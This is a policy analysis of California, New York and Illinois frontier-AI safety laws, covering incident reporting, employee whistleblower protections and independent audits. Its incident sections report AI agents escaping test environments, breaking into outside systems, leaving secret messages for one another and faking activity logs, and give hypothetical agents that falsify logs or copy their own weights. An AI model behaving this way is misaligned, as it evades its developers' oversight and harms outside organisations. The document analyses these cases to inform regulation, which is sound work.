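In the report, the developer gives the date of the event, explains why it qualifies, describes it in a short and plain statement, and says on the state's form whether it was associated with internal use. The developer can file an amended report when it learns more, but it does not have to, even if its first account turns out to be wrong. The option to amend mostly answers a complaint from business groups that opposed SB 53, which said a company may not know all the facts within 15 days.

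The developer must report imminent danger to an appropriate authority, such as the police, but only if a "critical safety incident" poses the danger. If thieves stole a model's weights and threatened to use them against a hospital the next day, the theft would not be a critical safety incident because nobody would have been injured yet. The state laws would therefore not require the developer to warn anyone. Any sensible company would call the police anyway, and other laws might require it to.

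### Stolen weights, near misses and deception

Theft of a model's weights may be the most serious security failure a developer can suffer, because the developer cannot recall the copies. The thief can remove the safeguards and run the model anywhere. Yet the developer does not have to report the theft until somebody is hurt as a result. If that happened eight months later, the reporting deadline would run only from when the developer learned of the harm, and the state would have lost eight months in which it could have prepared.

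Legislators deliberately narrowed the reporting requirement. The September 2025 amendments to SB 53 limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to the California Legislature. An earlier press release from Senator Wiener's office had listed major cyberattacks and loss of model control among the reportable incidents without mentioning injury.

Near misses fall outside the definition for the same reason. If a frontier model helps a man produce a dangerous pathogen and the police arrest him on his way to release it, the developer does not have to report the case, because no harm has resulted. The state AI laws require almost no reports of near misses, although regulators in other fields, such as aviation, collect them because near misses reveal the same faults as accidents without the casualties.

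The deception clause is the exception, but it applies only if several conditions are met. For example, a coding agent working inside its developer's company might falsify its logs to hide that it skipped a tedious test. It has then deceived its developer and subverted the monitoring, but this is little evidence that a catastrophe is more likely. If the agent was instead hiding an attempt to copy its own weights to an outside server, the developer should report it, even though nobody has been hurt.

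Most real cases will fall between these two, and the acts do not say what "increased" is measured against. A developer might argue that its last risk assessment already assumed its models could falsify logs, so catching a model doing so demonstrates no increase. That would be perverse, because the companies that expected the worst would have the least to report. A more sensible test is whether the event would make an informed outsider think a catastrophe more likely than before.

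The deception must also be "against the frontier developer". If a bank runs the agent on its own computers and the agent deceives only the bank's monitoring, the clause does not apply.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then reviewed its past tests and disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations, according to the California State Assembly paper.

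Cal OES does not think SB 53 required a report on the OpenAI incident. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. He was clearly right about three of the four clauses. OpenAI did lose control of the agents in the ordinary sense, but no death or injury was reported, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

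The deception clause is harder to rule out. Its exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena also think the deception condition was arguably met.

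They were less sure about deception because, when they wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Better evidence came in late August, after Snow had given his view. According to Mission Local, METR's investigation found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. That seems to be a clear case of using deceptive techniques against monitoring.

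The remaining condition is a materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to satisfy. They point out that most improvements in AI make the possible consequences of misuse or accidents worse, and that this attack did little damage. But about 700 agents joined an attack on an outside company that nobody had told them to attack, and the acts list unsupervised cyberattacks and evading the developer's control among the routes to catastrophe. With METR's findings, the state would have a reasonable argument that OpenAI had to report the incident, though OpenAI might still win.

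The agents' activity on the open internet began on 9 July and OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, so a report to Cal OES that day might have met California's 15-day deadline. But Mission Local also reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. If any of that activity was reportable, the deadline passed long before the disclosure.

Anthropic has a much stronger case that it had no duty to report. Its models reached the internet because the test environment was set up incorrectly, and the public account does not suggest that the models deceived the company. Without deception or injury, none of the four clauses applies.

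The New York and Illinois acts were not yet in force, but a similar incident in 2027 would raise the same questions there, because the laws' definitions match. In the meantime, the public depends on companies to disclose incidents themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic did so, and Meta disclosed a similar incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But Mission Local notes that Reuters later linked OpenAI to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed.

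### What the states may do with the reports

State officials must review every incident report from a developer. Members of the public can also report incidents, but officials do not have to review those reports.

In California and Illinois, officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. New York's office may send reports to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General.

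Only New York expressly lets officials share the internal-use summaries as well. The sharing provisions in California and Illinois do not mention them, and both states tell officials to limit access to people who need to know. An official could argue that a federal security agency needs to know, but neither act clearly permits sharing the summaries with one. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing, since the federal government would lead in a national security emergency and these summaries may contain the most relevant warnings. They also want governments to be able to alert companies at risk. None of the three states' sharing provisions would let officials send hospitals an incident report that revealed a flaw in software the hospitals use, although officials could presumably warn them in general terms.

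All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public-records laws, so a journalist cannot use those laws to obtain them. New York's exemption has a drafting error. The New York State Senate text exempts internal-use reports made under section 1421 of the act, but section 1422 is the one that requires them. Someone who wanted the summaries could argue that the exemption does not cover them, but a court would probably treat the section number as a mistake, because section 1421 requires no such report.

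The states will produce yearly overviews of the incidents they have reviewed, using anonymised and aggregated information, rather than release the reports themselves. California's begin on 1 January 2027 and New York's on 1 January 2028, while the first Illinois overview is due by 1 January 2029. Officials must send the overviews to the governor and legislature, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. California's act requires only the information on incidents, but New York and Illinois officials must also include anything else they consider relevant to the safety of frontier models, which could include trends in the internal-use summaries.

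Anonymity will be hard to preserve because there are so few frontier developers. If California reported a single incident in a year when one company had been in the news, most readers would guess which company it was. Officials may therefore publish little more than a count of incidents.

Cal OES has not yet published a count of the incident reports and internal-use summaries it has received. Its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a confidential portal for submitting them but gives no figures, and its list of *Reports to the Legislature* had nothing on SB 53 in August 2026. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any developer has sent a summary. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If Cal OES keeps to the view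 it took of the OpenAI incident, its first report could show no critical safety incidents for a year in which AI agents repeatedly broke into other organisations' systems.

### Is the definition too narrow?

Arnold and Llerena argue that the definition defeats the purpose of reporting. If only mass casualties or enormous losses trigger a report, officials will already know about most of the incidents reported to them. The deception clause, by contrast, requires a developer to work out whether its model deceived it, and whether the risk of catastrophe rose, before it knows whether to report. An investigation after the report should answer those questions.

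In SB 53's findings, as reproduced in AGORA, the legislature wrote that timely reports let the government respond when advanced capabilities emerge that "may pose a threat to the public". If developers report only injuries, the government will often learn of these capabilities too late to respond.

Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report model theft and loss of control even if they cause no harm. They would also require reports of events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced biological or cyber capabilities, or that expose failures of safety and security. They also want reports to be more detailed. After the Hugging Face incident, outsiders wanted to know how strong the test environment was, how OpenAI noticed the breach and whether there had been earlier warnings. A short and plain statement would not answer these questions. METR's investigation did not answer all of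 them either, because the investigators had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded.

The usual objection to a wider duty is that it would overwhelm a small agency with trivial reports. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the legislature did not mean SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI company. The objection is fair for the broadest definitions. If a company monitored a billion outputs and its model worked around a filter or permission check in one of every 10,000, a duty to report each case would produce 100,000 reports. Each report would also be another sensitive document for the state to protect.

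The concern is much weaker for a modest extension. The California governor's office counted "dozens" of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Even if the true number is several times higher, an agency could read that many reports in a year. The legislature's analysts expected Cal OES to spend perhaps a few million dollars a year on its work under SB 53. New York and Illinois can also pass their costs on to large developers, so more reports would not necessarily cost taxpayers more.

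States could also vary the deadline with the severity of the event. Under the EU's Code of Practice, as CSIS describes it, companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for various other harms. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers send a brief notice first if a full report would interfere with containing the incident, and report less urgent events periodically. According to the Carnegie study led by Scott Singer, California still has to decide how to sort incident information, and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

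Industry is now also pressing for a change. OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, said in August that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). His administration's November recommendations, developed in consultation with Cal OES, include wider incident reporting.

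The best first step would be to drop the injury requirement for stolen weights and for models that escape their developer's control and reach outside systems. Both are serious and much easier to recognise than deception, and neither should happen often enough to overwhelm an agency. The legislatures would have to make this change, because even New York's office could hardly use its rule-making power to remove a condition the act states plainly.

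## Internal governance and protection for employees who raise concerns

A developer's disclosures to the public or the state depend on what its own staff do first. Someone has to decide whether a worrying test result should delay a release, and a colleague may disagree. The three acts leave that decision almost entirely to the developer, but California and Illinois protect some employees who object to it.

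### What a developer must describe

Two of the ten framework topics concern governance. One is the internal practices that ensure staff carry out the framework, and the other is the review of risk assessments and safeguards before a model is released or used extensively within the company.

The acts do not require a board committee, a safety officer or a right of veto. A company could write that its head of product reads the test results and decides alone. That is a bad arrangement, because the same person has to get products out on time, but a short description of it might satisfy California, since it is still a governance practice. New York would require a more detailed description but not a better arrangement. Illinois comes closest to expecting a senior person in charge, because an auditor must assess each year how the developer designates and empowers such people.

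OpenAI's 2026 framework for SB 53 covers the allocation of responsibility in about 130 words. It names OpenAI OpCo LLC as the company responsible for complying with the act and mentions continuing legal and compliance reviews, but not who carries them out or how often. It refers readers to an appendix of an older, voluntary document for details of how OpenAI decides on releases.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership's decisions on whether to accept the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) added that the committee can delay a release until the company has resolved any safety concerns. No state law requires anyone to have that power. In OpenAI's SB 53 framework, the committee's only role is to oversee material changes to the framework, so the company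 could probably remove the power to delay releases without breaching SB 53.

It is unclear whether the appendix counts as part of the SB 53 framework. If it does, OpenAI must publish and justify any material change to it within 30 days. Otherwise, OpenAI can change how it decides on releases without telling anyone. This may soon matter because OpenAI is preparing a new version of the older document, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

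Companies can also reorganise the teams that do the work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July; OpenAI says the team remains. OpenAI's SB 53 framework lets the Head of Preparedness propose changes but does not commit the company to keeping a preparedness team. A company that dissolved such a team could still comply with the acts if other staff did everything its framework describes.

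According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy last revised in July, staff draft a report on the risks of the company's models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans to develop or release models can go ahead. The policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement between them.

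The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, normally receive the report after the two have approved it. They must approve it themselves if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway. This exception is sensible because any company in a race can make that argument. Since April 2026 the trust can also request an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's record of changes. The state can enforce these promises only where Anthropic repeats them in its separate SB 53 framework.

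If a company skips a committee review that its framework requires, it has clearly broken the framework, but the public would probably learn of it only if someone inside the company came forward.

### Ownership and contact statements

From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file that identifies its owners. California has no such requirement.

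Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* reproduces New York's list of contents, and the Illinois list is nearly identical:

- the developer's business names, its main address and the address of every office in the state
- if the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more of the developer, and everyone who did in the previous five years
- if the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, only those who own 50% or more of the developer
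- three contacts, the first of whom must answer the state's inquiries

Developers must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. They must renew it sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially. A developer that fails to file faces a daily fine.

The ownership list helps officials apply the revenue test, which counts the sales of any company that controls the developer. The list becomes much less informative once the developer sells shares to the public. A private developer must list an investor who owns 40% of it, but can omit the same investor after going public, even though 40% may be enough to control the company in practice.

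Both states will publish the names of the developers that have filed, but not their contact details. These will be the first official lists of companies that consider themselves large frontier developers, so a journalist could ask why a well-known laboratory was missing. The acts expressly exempt incident reports from public-records requests but not ownership information, though other exemptions might cover it.

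The statements do less to hold people inside the company accountable. The contact person receives inquiries but does not need to have any authority over safety. Nobody has to sign a statement that the company is following its framework, although executives of listed American companies must sign a similar statement about their financial reports.

### What a covered employee may disclose

Suppose a biologist in San Francisco tests models for a large developer. She finds that a new model gives beginners real help with a pathogen, and her manager removes the finding from the summary the company is about to publish.

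She is a "covered employee" because she is responsible for assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition also includes employees who manage or address that risk. California and Illinois protect her if she has reasonable cause to believe that her information shows a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if she turns out to be wrong. The misleading summary would probably be a violation, and the model's abilities might be such a danger.

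The acts set no limit on risk, so a company can release a dangerous model without violating them. Under the second ground, the biologist could still report the danger.

A covered employee may go to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. She can also use the state's existing hotline for workers. Illinois also lists its emergency management agency, but California does not list Cal OES, the agency that receives developers' incident reports. Neither list includes journalists or independent researchers.

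The company may not punish her for the disclosure or use a rule or contract to prevent it. A confidentiality agreement therefore cannot stop her from going to the Attorney General, but these provisions would not protect her if she gave the same results to a newspaper. Anthropic goes further on one point in its voluntary policy, promising that non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of the company, will not stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

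Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about these rights. It can either post a notice at work and also inform new and remote staff, or give employees a written notice each year and have them acknowledge it.

California's employee protections cover more models than the rest of SB 53 does. In the text AGORA reproduces, the employee provisions define catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models, not frontier models. A covered employee at Anthropic in California could therefore make a protected report about a serious danger from a Claude model below the computing threshold for frontier models. Illinois protects reports of danger only when they concern frontier models.

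### The anonymous internal channel

A large developer must also give covered employees a way to report concerns to the company anonymously. The biologist only needs to believe in good faith that her information indicates a danger or a violation. The company must update her every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. Because her report is anonymous, the company needs something like an online mailbox, which she can open with a case number, to send her these updates.

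The company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person, but the acts do not forbid it from doing so.

The timing makes this channel a poor way to stop a release. If the biologist files a report on 5 January about a model due out on 20 January, the first update may arrive in early February and the directors may not hear about the report until the end of March. The channel is more useful for establishing what the company knew, because directors can hardly claim after the quarterly report that nobody told them about the problem.

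Anonymity may also offer little protection. If only six people saw the pathogen results, the manager can probably guess who reported them. The ban on retaliation therefore has to protect employees even when the company knows or suspects who made the report.

Anthropic's voluntary policy gives all staff a similar channel for reporting breaches of it. Employees can take a complaint to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the recipients must include a board member. The state laws do not require an alternative recipient of this kind.

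### If the company retaliates

Suppose the biologist goes to the Attorney General and the company dismisses her three weeks later, citing a reorganisation. In California she can sue. She must first show that her disclosure more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her for legitimate reasons anyway. The company's standard of proof is much higher than hers, which is appropriate because it holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

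If an employee wins her lawsuit, the court can order the company to pay her attorney's fees. She can also ask early in the case for an injunction, which could return her to her job until the case is decided. When deciding whether to grant it, the court must consider whether the company's treatment of her would scare colleagues out of speaking up. An injunction stays in effect during an appeal.

The Illinois General Assembly copied most of California's employee protections but left out these remedies. Employees cannot sue under SB 315, and its civil penalties do not cover retaliation, so a worker who suffers retaliation would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* advises developers to review their whistleblower policies and reporting channels against SB 315.

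California and Illinois both exempt covered employees' reports from public-records requests, though Illinois cites the wrong section of its act. New York made a similar error for internal-use summaries. From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must produce a yearly overview of the reports the office has reviewed, leaving out information that would compromise an employee's confidentiality.

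### What general whistleblower law adds

The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act has no employee protections, but it leaves rights under other laws in place. The most important of these laws is section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which protects any employee who tells a supervisor or public body about something they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The employee must usually try to raise the matter with the employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as imminent danger. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for reinstatement, lost pay and attorney's fees.

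The Illinois Whistleblower Act has covered reports of both violations and public dangers since 2025, and it also provides for reinstatement, lost pay and attorney's fees. California's general law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers reports of violations but not of dangers that break no law. The result for different people is roughly as follows:

| Person | California | New York | Illinois |
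|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tester on staff | Violations and dangers, under SB 53 | Violations and dangers, under general law | Violations and dangers, under SB 315 and general law |
| Engineer outside the safety team | Violations only, under general law | Violations and dangers, under general law | Violations and dangers, under general law |
| Freelance contractor | Protected only if legally an employee | Violations and dangers, under general law | Protected only if legally an employee |
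| Former employee | Unclear | Violations and dangers, under general law | Some protection, including against interference with future jobs |

Whether an engineer is a covered employee depends more on the work than on the job title. Someone who guards model weights against theft probably is, because a theft that leads to injury is a critical safety incident. Someone who maintains the computers used for training probably is not, even if they are the first to notice a model tampering with its logs.

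A freelancer who works much like a staff member may legally be an employee in California or Illinois. A tester employed by an outside evaluation firm is in a weaker position, because the developer can stop hiring the firm.

A former employee does not fit easily into a definition that covers an employee "responsible for" managing risk. The company can no longer dismiss them, but it might sue them for breaking a confidentiality agreement. If they signed the agreement while they were a covered employee, they have a good argument that the company had no right to include a clause blocking protected disclosures.

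New York therefore protects more kinds of worker than California, although the RAISE Act contains none of these protections. This advantage is limited because section 740 mainly helps people who work in New York, and many of the leading developers' staff work in California. New York also does not require an anonymous channel, monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors.

### Is the covered group too small?

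California's legislature called whistleblower protections "key instruments to increase transparency", and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex helps explain why. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that "internal expert judgments", including those of the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company also said it had no definitive way to assess such autonomy. Only people inside the company could know how confident the experts were or whether any had objected.

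Critics can fairly object that the people who first see a problem are often not on the safety team. A programmer may discover that a monitoring system has been off for a week, or a salesperson may learn that a customer has access to a model without its safeguards. The developer also assigns responsibilities, so it can keep the group of protected employees small.

Anthropic's practice supports the objection. Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and expects them to raise concerns if the public version leaves out too much. Many of those readers may not be covered employees. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law would ban punishing "employees who raise concerns about violations", without limiting the protection to safety staff.

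Supporters of the narrower protection usually argue that safety staff are best placed to recognise a catastrophic risk and that general law protects everyone else. A broader right might also draw complaints from people who misunderstand a test or have an unrelated grievance. This argument is fairly strong for violations, because general law protects employees who report them in all three states. Courts must also interpret SB 53 liberally, so a judge could treat the programmer who found the broken monitoring as someone responsible for "addressing" risk.

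Protection is weak for employees who report dangers that break no law, and an ordinary engineer in California has none. California should extend SB 53's protection for these reports to all employees and to individual contractors. This would add little risk to trade secrets, because the protected disclosures would still go only to officials and people inside the company.

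## Independent audits

Employees can report a breach only if they happen to see it and are willing to risk their careers. Illinois adds a more systematic check by requiring each large developer to pay an outsider to look for breaches every year. The California and New York acts also mention outside parties, but for a different purpose, and summaries of the three laws often confuse the two purposes.

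### Disclosure, evaluation and audit

In June 2026 METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5. This was a third-party evaluation, in which an outsider examines a model's abilities or safeguards. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that every public model METR had previously tested had failed. METR did not have enough hard tasks to find the limit of the model's abilities. Using a little extra information from Anthropic, it still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

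None of the three states requires an evaluation like this. A large developer only has to disclose in its transparency report the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used none could say so and still comply, unless its own framework promised outside tests.

A compliance audit examines the company's conduct. An auditor reviewing the release of Mythos 5 would check whether Anthropic's framework called for an outside evaluation, whether one took place in time, and whether the company described it accurately in its transparency report. The auditor would not repeat METR's tests.

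| | Question | Where the law requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of outside testing | How far did outsiders take part in assessing the model? | All three states |
| Third-party evaluation | What can the model do, and do its safeguards work? | Nowhere |
| Compliance audit | Did the company do what the law and its own framework require? | Illinois |

Under the enacted Illinois text, the auditor checks "compliance with the requirements of this Section". That may involve reading the company's risk assessments, but the auditor does not have to decide whether they are right. Even law firms blur the distinction between auditing compliance and auditing safety. Morrison Foerster describes the duty as "safety audits of frontier AI models", and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes auditors "examining model risks and mitigations".

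### The audit clauses that California and New York dropped

SB 53 included an audit requirement for part of the summer of 2025. The Assembly's privacy committee added it in July, and the California State Assembly analysis presents it as a way to carry out the California Report's recommendation on third-party assessment. The committee chose a narrow version of that recommendation, which would have required yearly audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, rather than expert tests of their models. The audits would not have started until 2030, to give what the analysis calls a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow.

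The committee approved the amended bill 9–0 despite renewed objections from technology companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said developers would define their own protocols and publish them, "and then they will have to follow them". Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes the audits as a check on whether large developers were keeping those promises.

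By September, the bill no longer included the audit requirement, which would not have applied to anyone for more than four years. A later California State Assembly analysis lists the removal among several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

New York also dropped an audit requirement. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that the state initially passed one similar to Illinois's in the RAISE Act, but that negotiators removed it after months of talks in which industry had heavy influence. The report does not identify which version of the bill contained it. The law that takes effect in January does not require audits, and press reports that say it does are wrong.

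Illinois kept its audit requirement even though the technology trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. A bill in Michigan would also require audits.

### How the Illinois audit works

From 1 January 2028, a large developer must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit". A company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days before the duty begins. For example, if a frontier developer's revenue first passed $500 million in 2028, it would become a large developer on 1 January 2029, and its audit duty would start on 1 April.

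The developer picks the auditor, subject to limits in the Illinois General Assembly text. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. A firm without such experts on its permanent staff, such as an accounting firm, could therefore qualify if it has a record of hiring them for this kind of work.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. This rules out an auditor that owns shares in the developer, or an evaluation start-up in which the developer has invested. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results, which rules out a bonus for a favorable report.

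The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including full versions of documents that the developer published with redactions. The developer can impose security rules, including on-site reading, a confidentiality agreement, and limits on note-taking and copying. These limits are reasonable for documents that describe how to defeat a model's safeguards. But if a developer stopped its auditor from keeping notes, nobody could later check how the auditor reached its opinion, as others can with the working papers that financial auditors keep.

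The word "materials" may also not cover people and systems. The act does not expressly let the auditor interview staff, watch a test or use the model. An auditor could require this access before certifying the results, and a company that refused would have trouble getting a signed report.

The report must contain:

1. whether the developer has substantially complied with the requirements
2. any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improvement
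3. a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including how it designates and empowers the senior staff responsible
4. a list of the people who took part in the audit
5. the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have
6. the methods used and the kind of information reviewed
7. the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The words "substantially" and "material" leave room for small lapses. If a company's framework requires a test every three months and one test is four days late, the auditor can probably leave the delay out of the report. If the company skips a test before a major release, the report should include the lapse and the company's explanation.

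Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with appropriate redactions, along with a high-level summary of the findings. The developer writes the summary, so readers have reason to compare it with the report. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it has a frontier model deployed and for five years after that. A developer that never hires an auditor faces a fine.

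### What a clean report would mean

The acts set no limit on risk, so a company can release a dangerous model and still pass its audit. Suppose a company's framework leaves release decisions to its chief executive, who approves a model despite alarming results on biology tests. If the company published accurate summaries of those results, the auditor could truthfully report full compliance.

Vague commitments also make a clean audit report easier to get. A company that promises an outside review of every model and misses one could get a worse report than a company that promises only that it "may also solicit external expert input", which the NYU Stern Center gives as an example of a commitment no auditor can meaningfully test. Readers therefore need to look at the framework and the audit report together.

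Companies might also advertise a clean audit report. A developer that announced "our model has passed an independent safety audit" would probably mislead customers about the model's risks, and the ban on false and misleading statements might apply.

The Illinois act limits the audit to compliance with "this Section", which covers the framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risks, false statements and redactions. The duties to report critical safety incidents and to protect employees are in other sections, so a developer that had concealed an incident from the state could in principle receive a clean report. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (Cooley, 2026) and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues) describe the audit too broadly, as a check on compliance with the whole act.

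This gap is smaller in practice because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents. An auditor checking whether staff followed that procedure would look at the incidents they recorded and might well notice one that the company had failed to report.

The Illinois legislature may have intended a wider audit. The state can let developers comply with a federal law instead of its own act, but only if that law requires independent audits of both their risk assessments and their incident reporting, and it would be odd to require more of a federal substitute than of the Illinois audit.

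### What the first audit can cover

The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor both begin on 1 January 2028. An auditor who started on 3 January could check that the framework exists and addresses all ten topics, but would have only two days of compliance to examine and could hardly tell whether staff follow it.

Accountants who report on a company's security controls can describe the design of the controls on a given date or test how well they worked over several months. The second kind of report is much more useful because a company can design a good procedure and then ignore it. The Illinois act does not state which kind an AI developer needs or what period the audit must cover.

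Some other duties, namely transparency reports, internal-use summaries and the ban on false statements, apply in Illinois from January 2027, so the first audit can cover a full year of them. The auditor could also look at how the company followed its California framework during 2027 to help assess its internal controls, although a departure from the framework that year would probably not violate Illinois law.

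The most informative first audit would start early in 2028, follow the company through the year and end with a report in early 2029. The act appears to allow this, since it requires the developer to hire an auditor each year but sets no deadline for finishing the audit. Without a deadline, a reluctant company could also hire an auditor in December 2028 and receive the report late in 2029. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins, which would at least reveal missing records while there is still time to start keeping them.

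### The state's copy of the report

The developer must send the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If officials ask for access, the developer must grant it, again "with redactions". These provisions do not entitle officials to read more than the public can.

But another part of the act exempts from public-records requests "any unredacted version" of an audit report that either office holds. The exemption would be pointless if the offices could never have one. It may be left over from an earlier draft in which they received the full text. It could also cover reports that a developer hands over voluntarily or that the Attorney General obtains during a lawsuit. An exemption from disclosure does not by itself give officials the power to demand a document, so a developer that refused to provide the unredacted report would have the stronger argument.

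For example, if an auditor found that a company had skipped a test involving a particular pathogen, the company might remove the description of the test to protect public safety. The Attorney General would learn that something had gone wrong but might not be able to tell how dangerous it was. This is also inconsistent with the rest of the act, which gives the same officials confidential incident reports and summaries of internal risks. The legislature could fix this by requiring developers to send both offices the full report, which an existing exemption would keep confidential.

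### The argument for audits

Supporters of audits argue that most breaches of a framework happen inside the company, where the public cannot see them. They say an auditor with access to the company's records can find these breaches and will report them honestly, and that a company that expects this will take more care to follow its framework.

Few people dispute that outsiders have difficulty telling when a developer breaches its framework. The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York yet has a clear mechanism for verifying compliance. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported SB 315, complains in *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* that AI companies "grade their own homework".

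In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a lapse of the kind an auditor might find. The company has filters that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. An auditor could discover this without knowing any biology, by comparing a list of the places where people use the model with a list of the places where the filters run. A yearly audit might still have taken most of those eleven months to reach the problem, and the lapse would have breached the framework only if the framework promised filters there.

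Other promises are much harder to check. If a framework requires "adequate" safeguards against a model that tries to deceive its developer, the auditor has to know what counts as adequate. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, doubts that anyone knows this yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model may score well on existing tests only because it learned to do well on them in training.

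Cotra therefore wants outside groups to focus on producing and publishing new evidence. If they publish it along with their conclusions, other scientists can judge the quality of their work, and competing companies can learn from one another's methods. This is a fair objection to relying on audits alone, but it is less persuasive against having them, because an auditor can establish whether a filter was running or a committee met even while the science is unsettled.

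### Standards for a new kind of audit

The Illinois act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are a specific set of rules for auditing financial statements. They cover matters such as planning, evidence and independence, which apply to almost any audit, but they do not explain how to tell whether a company properly tested a model's hacking ability. The legislature did not define the phrase or name a body to write standards for this work.

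The trade groups that opposed the bill argued that the audit duty was premature because there were no certified auditors, no auditing methods and no canonical safety standards to audit against. The NYU Stern Center replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will create demand for the missing expertise. It also points out that the audit tests whether a company complies with its own framework, so the audit does not require agreement on how safe a model should be.

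The center's reply works well for procedural promises. Checking whether the right executive approved a release is similar to work auditors already do at banks. The trade groups have a stronger point about technical promises, where two competent auditors might reach different conclusions from the same records. A developer could exploit this by choosing the auditor with the most lenient methods.

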